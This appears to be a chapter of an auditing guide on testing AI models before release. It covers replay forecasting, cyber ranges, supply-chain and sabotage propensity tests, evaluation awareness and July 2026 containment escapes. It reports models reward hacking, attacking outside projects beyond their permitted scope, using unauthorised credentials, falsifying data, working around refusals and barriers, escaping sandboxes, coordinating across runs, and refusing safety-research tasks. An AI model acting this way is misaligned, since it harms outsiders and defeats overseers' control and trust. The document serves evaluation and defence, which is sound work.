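The rate of false claims about tools more than tripled between the two models, and replay predicted this increase almost exactly. But five of the 20 forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

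A developer may care less about the exact rate of a problem than about whether it will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made up of real requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They tested predictions for nine kinds of forbidden content across three changes of model, 27 in all. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54 percent).

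Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, replay's lead is smaller, with 9 of 10 predictions correct against 7 of 10. Across all 27 predictions, including those where the rate barely changed, replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16.

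Replay had more difficulty beating a much cruder method, which assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common with the new model as with the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the statistical measure the researchers had chosen in advance. They point out that replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Selecting those categories favours replay, because assuming no change guarantees an error of at least that size in each of them, and nobody knows before a release which categories they will be. Replay was closer in only three of the nine categories with smaller changes. A sensible but untested rule would be to start from the old rate and depart from it only when replay predicts a large change.

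Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table shows the April forecasts, which are blind but came after the release. After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes in their baselines, and correcting each one made replay look worse. Replay still gave better rate estimates than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, but the researchers no longer count this as confirming their hypothesis. The favourable results are easier to believe because the team published these details.

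### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI had not been tracking. The model sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what its developer intended.

When the researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, their automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. Because the new model writes the reply, replay can expose a fault that is absent from the old conversations. The finding is encouraging but limited, since it concerns one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. They found no other new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so they had no other case on which to test the audit.

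The worst forecast was also for calculator hacking. Replay predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any large gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. This gap explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed the problem.

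Faulty software is easier to correct than a change in what users ask for. But in its later system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and still found a median error of 1.5. It therefore compared a simulation of the old model with a simulation of the new one. If the simulation halves the apparent rate for both models, the ratio of the two rates is still correct. The comparison corrects only for distortions that affect both models equally, and it leaves the actual rate unknown.

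The age of the conversations matters too. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than they did from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. Even so, Williams and colleagues now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

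Replaying a past task is harder with a coding agent than with a chatbot, which can often write its next reply from the conversation alone. An agent may take hundreds of steps in which it reads files, runs programs and contacts online services, and many of those files and services will have changed since the original task. Connecting an unreleased model to the real files and services could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. To avoid these problems, OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools' responses.

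Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the imitating model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of tool responses from other tasks, and read-only access to network services. If the new agent opens a file that the old agent also opened, the imitating model can repeat what the old agent saw. If the new agent runs a program that the old agent did not, the imitating model can run it on the copy of the code. The method works less well when the new agent acts very differently from the old one, because the original record is then less useful.

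To check how realistic the imitation was, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the opening of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If the endings were indistinguishable, the judge would choose the simulated one half the time. It chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the imitator had no aids and 49.5 percent when it had all four. A better judge might still tell the endings apart, and an ending can look realistic without containing the right amount of misbehaviour. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself was a better check, and it produced rates of misbehaviour close to those in the real records.

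The GPT-5.6 system card compares simulated behaviour with later use. In simulation, the model GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use of the new model. This is useful evidence because the simulation correctly predicted a result the company would not have wanted. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction was not based only on old records.

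### The simulation of GPT-6 Astra

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed Codex tasks from its own staff with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor graded the final part of each task for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor flagged neither model at that level.

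OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 serious flags (level 3 or above) for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 tasks. OpenAI later published a similar comparison for GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra, on 50,319 tasks.

| Comparison | Model | Serious flags | Tasks | Rate | Flags per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 54,218 | 0.063 percent | 63 |
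| Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 54,218 | 0.135 percent | 135 |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | 42 | 50,319 | 0.083 percent | 83 |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66 | 50,319 | 0.131 percent | 131 |

Astra received 53 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, or about one in every 1,600 tasks instead of one in every 740. The counts are small, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 30 to 69 percent. For GPT-6 Sol the reduction was 36 percent, with an interval of about 6 to 57 percent.

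These ranges allow for chance but not for mistakes by the monitor. Wrongly flagging only 0.06 percent of harmless tasks would account for nearly all of Astra's flags. Mistakes that were equally common for both models would understate Astra's advantage, while a monitor that recognised GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour more easily would overstate it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cited the result on release day as evidence of better alignment, but it also said that Astra's chain of thought, which the monitor relied on, is less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra's reasoning also showed signs of suspecting a test more often than Sol's (in 9.6 percent of tasks, against 2.8 percent), but leaving out the tasks where either model showed such signs made little difference to the result.

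The overall improvement was uneven. Milder flags fell from 19.46 to 13.62 percent of tasks, but Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials. In one of the serious cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it read Slack messages with a service's credential that nobody had authorised it to use.

The simulation was also somewhat less convincing than in the earlier study, since a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6 percent of the time. The tasks came from OpenAI employees, whose work may differ greatly from customers' work. OpenAI describes the results as an additional signal about the risks of internal use rather than a direct measure of safety outside the company. The fall in serious flags is good evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor on this kind of work, but it can't be used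 to estimate how often Astra will misbehave when the public uses it.

### Auditors without private logs

Developers can rarely share private conversations with outsiders, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations, could replace the private ones. Its creators had offered people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their anonymised conversations. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the rates in real use.

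With WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. If the forecast were 10 cases in 100,000, an average error would put the real rate at about 4 or 24 with WildChat, and about 6 or 18 with private data. An auditor could use WildChat to distinguish a problem that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies from one that occurs 1,000 times, but not to detect a modest improvement. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better in a given category. They were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

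Two members of the team examined the public data more closely in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). Using five models, they found that 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents as in the others. WildChat's conversations are old and mostly short, with about two-thirds of the sample containing at most two user messages. This makes it a poor guide to agent-related behaviour, so an auditor should not rely on it to approve an agent.

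Outside auditors usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Errors rose more in some categories. Sheahan and Carroll found that they roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a guess as a fact, because a grader can recognise this more easily if it can see signs of uncertainty in the chain of thought.

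Public conversations can be used to compare models from different companies, which private logs cannot. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Repeating the ranking with a second judge made almost no difference, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. An independent auditor should therefore use judges from several companies.

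An auditor can run a useful replay with only public data and query access to the model before release. But the error figures come from OpenAI's private logs and may not apply to other developers' models. The evidence would be better if the auditor wrote the graders, the developer ran them on its own conversations, and the auditor checked how the developer drew the sample. This would also keep users' messages inside the company.

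### What replay leaves out

Replay relies on people using the new model much as they used the old one. People find new uses for a more capable model, and a new tool can create failures that no old conversation would reveal. A company also has no past conversations to replay for its first product. The bank could replay customers' written exchanges with its staff, but people may ask a machine for different things. Once the agent has been in use for a few months, its own conversations would give the bank better material for testing the next release.

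Even a large developer's records are incomplete. The ChatGPT study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide may be more likely to choose a private setting, so the sample may contain too few of them.

Replay is also limited as a test of how the new model handles determined attackers, because the old conversations record attacks on the old model and the user's messages can't adapt to the new model's replies. OpenAI says it still needs red teaming and other adversarial tests.

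The method also generates only one new reply per conversation, and the earlier replies come from the older model, so it could miss harms that build up gradually, such as a chatbot agreeing a little more each day with a user's delusions. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

Very rare harms will usually not appear in the sample, and OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Testers could include more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correct the estimate for this, or extrapolate as Jones and colleagues did, but Williams and colleagues leave this to future work.

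The evidence that replay works comes from OpenAI, which uses replay to support its own releases. OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the graders and holds the logs. It also used the same graders before and after release, so if a grader missed subtle manipulation, both rates would be too low and the forecast would still look accurate. The study shows how well replay predicts the graders' later results, which may differ from the harm users experience. An outside auditor could check the graders by having people grade a sample of the same conversations.

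Published forecasts make a developer easier to hold to account only if somebody checks them later. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but said it could not validate them fairly, because it had changed the simulation so much by the time it prepared the GPT-5.6 system card. It promised to prioritise such checks in future. An auditor could require the developer to keep a working copy of the old simulation and graders until it has published a comparison of the forecasts with the model's behaviour after release.

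## Testing agents in simulated environments

Records of past use rarely contain the worst things an agent could do, such as breaking into a company's network or secretly sabotaging research. Testers therefore build simulated environments where the agent could do these things without hurting anyone. The bank's auditor could do this on a small scale by giving the refund agent an invented customer, a slow payment system and a forged invoice. For frontier models, testers may simulate a whole company network.

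### Ability and propensity

Some scenarios measure ability, or what an agent can do when asked. Testers give the agent a goal, such as taking control of a simulated network, and record how far it gets. Other scenarios measure propensity, or what the agent does unprompted. Testers give it a legitimate task and an opportunity to misbehave, then count how often it misbehaves.

Ability tests and propensity tests need opposite designs. In an ability test, the testers should help the agent as much as an attacker would, with good tools, plenty of time and no safeguards, because otherwise they may mistake a shortage of time for a lack of skill. In a propensity test, help invalidates the result, because if the instructions hint that breaking the rules would be welcome, the testers are measuring obedience rather than the agent's own tendency to break them.

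An audit may need to measure both how skilled a model is at attacks and how often it attempts them unprompted. A skilled model that never attacks unprompted is still dangerous if criminals can get past its safeguards, and a model that often tries to break into systems but lacks the skill may become dangerous when its developer improves it.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The Decoder reports that one of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts without login credentials and must reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete it.

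In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. On 30 April, AISI announced that GPT-5.5 had also completed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave new counts, including some for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development) and for a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before.

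| Announced | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| 30 April 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |

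AISI's May post does not explain why the success count for GPT-5.5 rose from 2 to 3, but the difference hardly matters, because any true success rate from about 7 to 55 percent is compatible with both results. Even the rise from 3 to 6 for Mythos Preview could easily be chance. The main evidence that the newer checkpoint is more capable is its success on Cooling Tower. An auditor should still record the checkpoint, since a developer can improve a model's abilities without changing its name.

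A single completed run shows that a model can finish the range, but a failed run is only weak evidence that it can't. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt and thought results would probably keep improving beyond that. Successful runs also need to be checked for cheating, because an agent that finds a shortcut to the answer hasn't demonstrated the skill the range is supposed to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

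#### A harder range

Both ranges imitate small networks that nobody is defending. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

AISI announced the first results on 1 December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 out of 11, after an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even with 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78 percent, by the formula behind the rule of three. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so cost would not deter many attackers.

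A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. The results are therefore evidence about attackers who already have a foothold in the network, and much weaker evidence about those who start outside it. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits. The machines ran automated protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. AISI had to turn off a built-in Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The network also had no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation,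 but he still advised organisations to reconsider their risks.

A range that a model either completes or fails can also exaggerate the difference between two models. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a smaller gap on the company's own set of ten long scenarios, where Sol succeeded 27 percent of the time on average and Astra 59 percent.

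### The supply-chain simulation

In September 2026 AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a propensity test prompted by real incidents in which agents had attacked outsiders during security tests. A language model wrote the 100 scenarios to the researchers' specification. In each, the agent has permission to attack one simulated target, its earlier attempts have failed, and the internet appears to be available by accident.

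The agent can keep trying, give up, or attempt a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target depends on. Such an attack would harm an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. In AISI's test, other language models simulated everything outside the model being tested, writing the responses from every tool, website and person.

The researchers ran each scenario five times. GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Even if the five runs of each scenario are counted as one independent trial, the difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is very unlikely to be due to chance.

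#### What the figures count

Astra reached the most serious stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outside project, in 29.2 percent of runs. This figure includes attempts that the project's simulated owner blocked. It excludes runs in which Astra went beyond its permitted target but ran out of turns while stuck at an earlier stage, so Souly and colleagues regard it as a lower bound for these scenarios.

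Counting only the last stage also mixes propensity with ability, because a less capable model might try to attack outsiders just as often but get stuck sooner. Part of the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore come from Astra's greater skill.

OpenAI's system card for Astra, published on 3 September, gives a different figure for AISI's test, with unsanctioned behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. That count comes from an earlier version of the simulation, which contained more mistakes that could reveal that the environment was artificial. AISI then improved the simulation, changed how it measured the model's suspicions, and published the 29.2 percent figure. The card also defines the behaviour less precisely than the later report, which counts each stage separately.

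Both figures describe the same model, so the increase can't be due to Astra becoming more aggressive. It also doesn't measure the effect of realism, because AISI changed several things at once. The later figure is better to quote because it comes from the better simulation and has a clearer definition. Neither figure estimates how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary work, because AISI told the language model that wrote the scenarios what kinds of situation were likely to provoke the behaviour, and few customers ask an agent to solve a nearly impossible hacking challenge.

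#### What testing without safeguards permits

AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that OpenAI uses to block harmful hacking. If the filters had been on, a run without an attack could have meant either that the model never tried or that a filter stopped it. Without that ambiguity, the test can support the conclusion that the model's training often failed to keep it within its permitted scope in these scenarios.

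The test doesn't show that OpenAI's released product would carry out such attacks in 29.2 percent of similar tasks. AISI thinks the filters would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but it didn't measure how much. An auditor judging the product would have to run the same scenarios again with every safeguard on. The first runs would still be useful, because comparing the two rates would show how much the product depends on its filters. The same applies to Zero Energy, where AISI also disabled the models' safeguards.

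#### The effect of the instructions

The original instructions listed the networks that the agent could attack and did not mention the internet. Astra reached the most serious stage in 26 of 50 runs on the ten scenarios that had provoked it most often in early testing. After Souly and colleagues added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. In the earlier version of the simulation, a clearer scope had reduced the count from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500.

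Stating limits explicitly takes little effort and is worthwhile for anyone who uses an agent. But 4 in 49 is still about 8 percent, and a company can't foresee every limit its instructions need to mention. A person asked to test one company's security would usually leave uninvolved parties alone without being told to.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. The same automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking helps only if somebody can refuse, so the bank should make sure that its agent's questions reach a member of staff and that the agent treats the lack of a reply as a refusal.

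#### Other tests of the same two models

OpenAI's system card describes several propensity tests in which Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, OpenAI planted a honeypot, a tempting but forbidden target, near a very hard hacking problem. Apollo Research tested whether the models would falsify data during simulated research into the welfare of AI models.

| Test | Behaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
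|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, supply chain | Attempting to deliver malicious code to an outside project | 6.3 percent | 29.2 percent |
| OpenAI, honeypot | Mounting a substantial attack on the forbidden target | 55.4 percent | 0 percent |
| OpenAI, blocked action | Trying to get round a reviewing program's refusal | 5 percent | 0 percent |
| OpenAI, warnings | Working around a barrier such as an access restriction | 64 percent | 19 percent |
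| Apollo, research data | Falsifying data labels | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

Astra looks like the more dangerous model in the first row, but the less dangerous one in the other four. One possible explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra to avoid cheating and unauthorised actions, and that this training carried over better to cases involving a forbidden service next to the task than to cases involving strangers on the internet. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on environments built to resemble the honeypot test. Its filters were off in that test too, so they don't explain the difference.

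OpenAI acknowledges that finding no attacks on the honeypot doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary, since the test used only two planted services. A general claim that Astra is "better aligned" therefore needs qualifying. A useful claim about how an agent tends to behave would name the situation, the temptation and what the agent was told about its limits.

### Sabotage scenarios

AISI also tests whether models would sabotage research into AI safety. Developers increasingly use models for this research, and a model that secretly did it badly could make its successors look safer than they are. In the tests, the model works as an assistant inside a simulated AI company, and the testers look for signs that it undermines the work without being asked to.

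The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) shows that refusals can complicate test results. The study gave research tasks to Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, and varied the stated reason for the work. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused, and refused much more when the stated reason was safety-related than when it was general. Opus 4.1 refused far less often. The Opus 4.5 preview refused less when it could reason before answering.

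An open refusal is much less worrying than hidden sabotage, because the researchers know the work hasn't been done. But a model that refuses half its tasks has half as many opportunities for sabotage, so testers should report sabotage as a share of the tasks the model accepted. Frequent refusals would also make a model a poor assistant for safety research, which matters if the developer plans to rely on it.

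In April 2026, AISI updated its method for newer models in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It later ran these tests on GPT-6 Astra. According to the system card, AISI found no unprompted sabotage and very few refusals, but the card doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate how high the true rate of sabotage might be.

Apollo's results show why the number of runs matters. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would show no falsification 84 percent of the time. Apollo also ran a control whose instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. As with AISI's scope sentence, a small change in the instructions made a large difference.

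### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* cites studies from 2025, including one by Apollo on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which found that models often recognize when they are being evaluated. In 2026, Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra expressed such awareness in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's highest level of reasoning effort, the figure was 50.6 percent.

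#### How testers measure it

Testers usually have another language model search the agent's chain of thought for statements about being in a test. They can also show a model the record of a task and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. The second method measures whether the model can tell the difference when asked, not whether it considered this during the task.

Searching the chain of thought misses any suspicion that the model doesn't express, and can miss expressed suspicions too. Astra's reasoning differed so much from earlier models' reasoning that AISI's tools sometimes missed its statements about the simulation, and Souly and colleagues began checking each message separately.

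The search also finds signs of evaluation awareness where no test is taking place. They appeared in 0.76 percent of tasks in the records of real coding work that OpenAI used for its replay of Astra. The right baseline for a rate measured in a test is therefore the rate in real use, rather than zero.

#### Why the bias can go either way

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes it look safer than it is. Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, both for this reason and because it had only three days for testing.

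A model may also behave worse because it thinks nobody can be hurt. Astra sometimes gave the artificial setting as its reason for attacking an outside project in AISI's simulation. If that belief caused the attacks, Astra would attack less often in the real world, and the 29.2 percent figure would overstate the danger. In ability tests, a model that suspects it is being tested might deliberately do badly, which would make it look less capable than it is.

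Souly and colleagues give reasons for not dismissing the attacks as play-acting. Within a single run, Astra often called the same target real at some points and simulated at others, and it sometimes attacked a target it had earlier called probably real. Some of its evidence for a simulation was false. For example, it claimed that a string was one character too short to be genuine, when the length was correct. The stated suspicion may therefore have been an excuse for the attacks rather than their cause. Even if it was the cause, an agent that attacks whenever it believes its surroundings are fake will do real harm when it is wrong.

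Removing the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't fully solve the problem of models recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the runs in which it mentions a test and 4 percent of the others. Its suspicion might have caused the difference, or the clumsiest scenarios might have been both the easiest to recognise as tests and the most tempting to misbehave in. To separate these explanations, testers have to change how realistic a scenario looks while keeping everything else the same.

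OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, testers can treat the result much like one from a test whose questions leaked into the training data. It separately counts cases where this reasoning seems to have led to the good behaviour the model got credit for. This count is closer to what an auditor needs to know, but it depends on the chain of thought accurately reflecting why the model acted.

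### Making a test harder to recognise

#### Realism

The most direct remedy is to make the simulation more realistic. AISI gave the model simulating the environment simple tools for calculations it kept getting wrong. It also instructed this model to check whether Astra had detected an inaccuracy and, if so, to go back and replace the faulty response. Extra turns gave it more opportunities to do this. Astra still detected some errors, and a more capable model will probably detect more.

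Even a real computer system can reveal which organisation is running an agent, which makes it easy for the agent to guess that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

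#### Continuation tests

A continuation test starts the agent partway through a task. Long tasks often produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Souly and colleagues wrote such summaries for most of their scenarios, listing what the agent had supposedly tried. The summaries let them study the late stage of a long, frustrating task without running all of it, and gave the agent a history that looked like ordinary work.

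However, the history is invented and might push the agent towards misbehaviour. The researchers checked that the summaries did not suggest a supply-chain attack. They also wrote some scenarios without summaries, and Astra still took unsanctioned actions in them. Those scenarios differed in other ways too, so the rates aren't comparable and nobody knows how much the summaries contributed.

Testers can make a continuation test more severe by starting it after the misbehaviour has begun. They might show an AI research assistant a record in which it has already altered some results, then see whether it continues, stops or reports the problem. This provides evidence about behaviour too rare to appear unprompted, but it can't show how often the model would start the sabotage on its own.

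#### Looking inside the model

The first two methods try to prevent suspicion, but researchers with access to a model's internal computations can also try to measure and suppress it. They compare the model's internal activity when it does and doesn't recognise a test, looking for a pattern that distinguishes the two. They then weaken that pattern and run the scenario again. If the model misbehaves more often, its suspicion had probably been improving its score. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), also cited in the case study, is about steering test awareness in this way.

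The method doesn't depend on the model expressing its suspicions in words. OpenAI's system card says that its findings on Astra's chain of thought make it more important to develop auditing techniques that look beyond the chain of thought. But the pattern may also be involved in other things, such as general caution, so weakening it could cause misbehaviour unrelated to tests. Researchers should therefore weaken other patterns by a similar amount and check that the behaviour doesn't change in the same way. Auditors with only black-box access can't weaken the pattern or run this check.

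### When tests escape

Testers have sometimes made simulated environments more realistic by giving agents access to part of the real world. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran agents on cyber challenges with live internet access. According to OpenAI, AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify how they could use the internet.

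In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the attempts failed and caused no real-world harm as far as AISI knows. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to cooperate with a supply-chain attack.

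AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and made it public on 4 August. Another testing organisation disclosed similar behaviour the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

AISI isn't sure how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent reasons that GitHub is "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have concluded that the developers on the site were part of the test. This incident supports AISI's argument that an agent's belief that it is in a simulation does little to protect the people around it.

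#### Other incidents in July

The same month, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They had been working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking tasks. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, whereas OpenAI's isolation failed.

Anthropic's incidents had another cause. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in environments built by an outside partner had left it online. Help Net Security reported that the company disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic counted four such incidents. To look for others, the company scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts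 the scan flagged. It found no others as serious. The size of the search suggests that testers can't rely on people to notice an escape by reading transcripts.

These agents were following instructions to break into something, and the testers had switched off safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. That is a sound design for an ability test, but it means the testers must rely on containment (the barriers that keep an agent's actions inside the test) in place of the safeguards a released product would have.

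#### Why containment affects the results

Containment protects outsiders and is also necessary for a valid result. An agent that can leave the test environment may find the answer elsewhere, in which case its score no longer measures the skill being tested. It may also affect other runs. One Mythos 5 agent left account details in a public place where agents running the same test could find them, and later added instructions for coordinating. If agents help one another, ten successful runs may include only one in which the agent solved the task independently.

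The containment has to be stronger than the agent, but testers often run the test to find out how strong the agent is. They can reduce the risk of escape by starting with no outside connections and adding them one at a time, while someone who can stop the run watches. They can also test the barriers directly. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

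#### What the testers changed

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI isolated its training and evaluations more strictly. It now encrypts saved copies of Astra and monitors every Astra task that uses tools, alerting staff who can stop the work. New models of this class must pass an alignment test before employees can use them, and OpenAI paused work that did not meet the new rules. It also built the honeypot test to check for similar behaviour in later models.

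AISI announced security changes to its own evaluations on 1 October and said that some work remained. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off and its supply-chain test on an entirely simulated internet. The supply-chain test recreates the circumstances of the July incident but can't reach any real people. AISI thinks that past incidents are a valuable source of tests, but that finding failures no model has yet shown is an unsolved problem.

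An agent without internet access can't download the tools that a human attacker would use, so it may look less capable than it is. Testers can compensate by copying the tools into the sandbox in advance. They can also simulate the internet, which avoids the danger of the agent attacking outsiders, but the simulation contains mistakes that the model may detect. For most audits, a simulation is a better compromise than real internet access, because testers can correct its mistakes and run it again, but they may not be able to undo a real attack.

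Before the agent starts, the auditor should check the bank's containment by trying to send £1 from the test copy to an account that the bank controls. If the money arrives, the test should not begin.

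## How test results enter the decision to release

Suppose the agent the bank wants to launch meets every criterion for ordinary use, and none of the 20 data attacks succeeds. But the testers achieve 3 of the 40 refund goals, all with uploaded documents. The bank had set a limit of 2, so the agent fails.

The bank could cancel the launch, or its engineers could fix the agent and have the testers start again. The bank could also launch the agent with the upload tool switched off, since none of the typed attacks worked. But the test results stop being valid whenever the bank changes a tool, so the auditor would have to test this version before supporting its launch.

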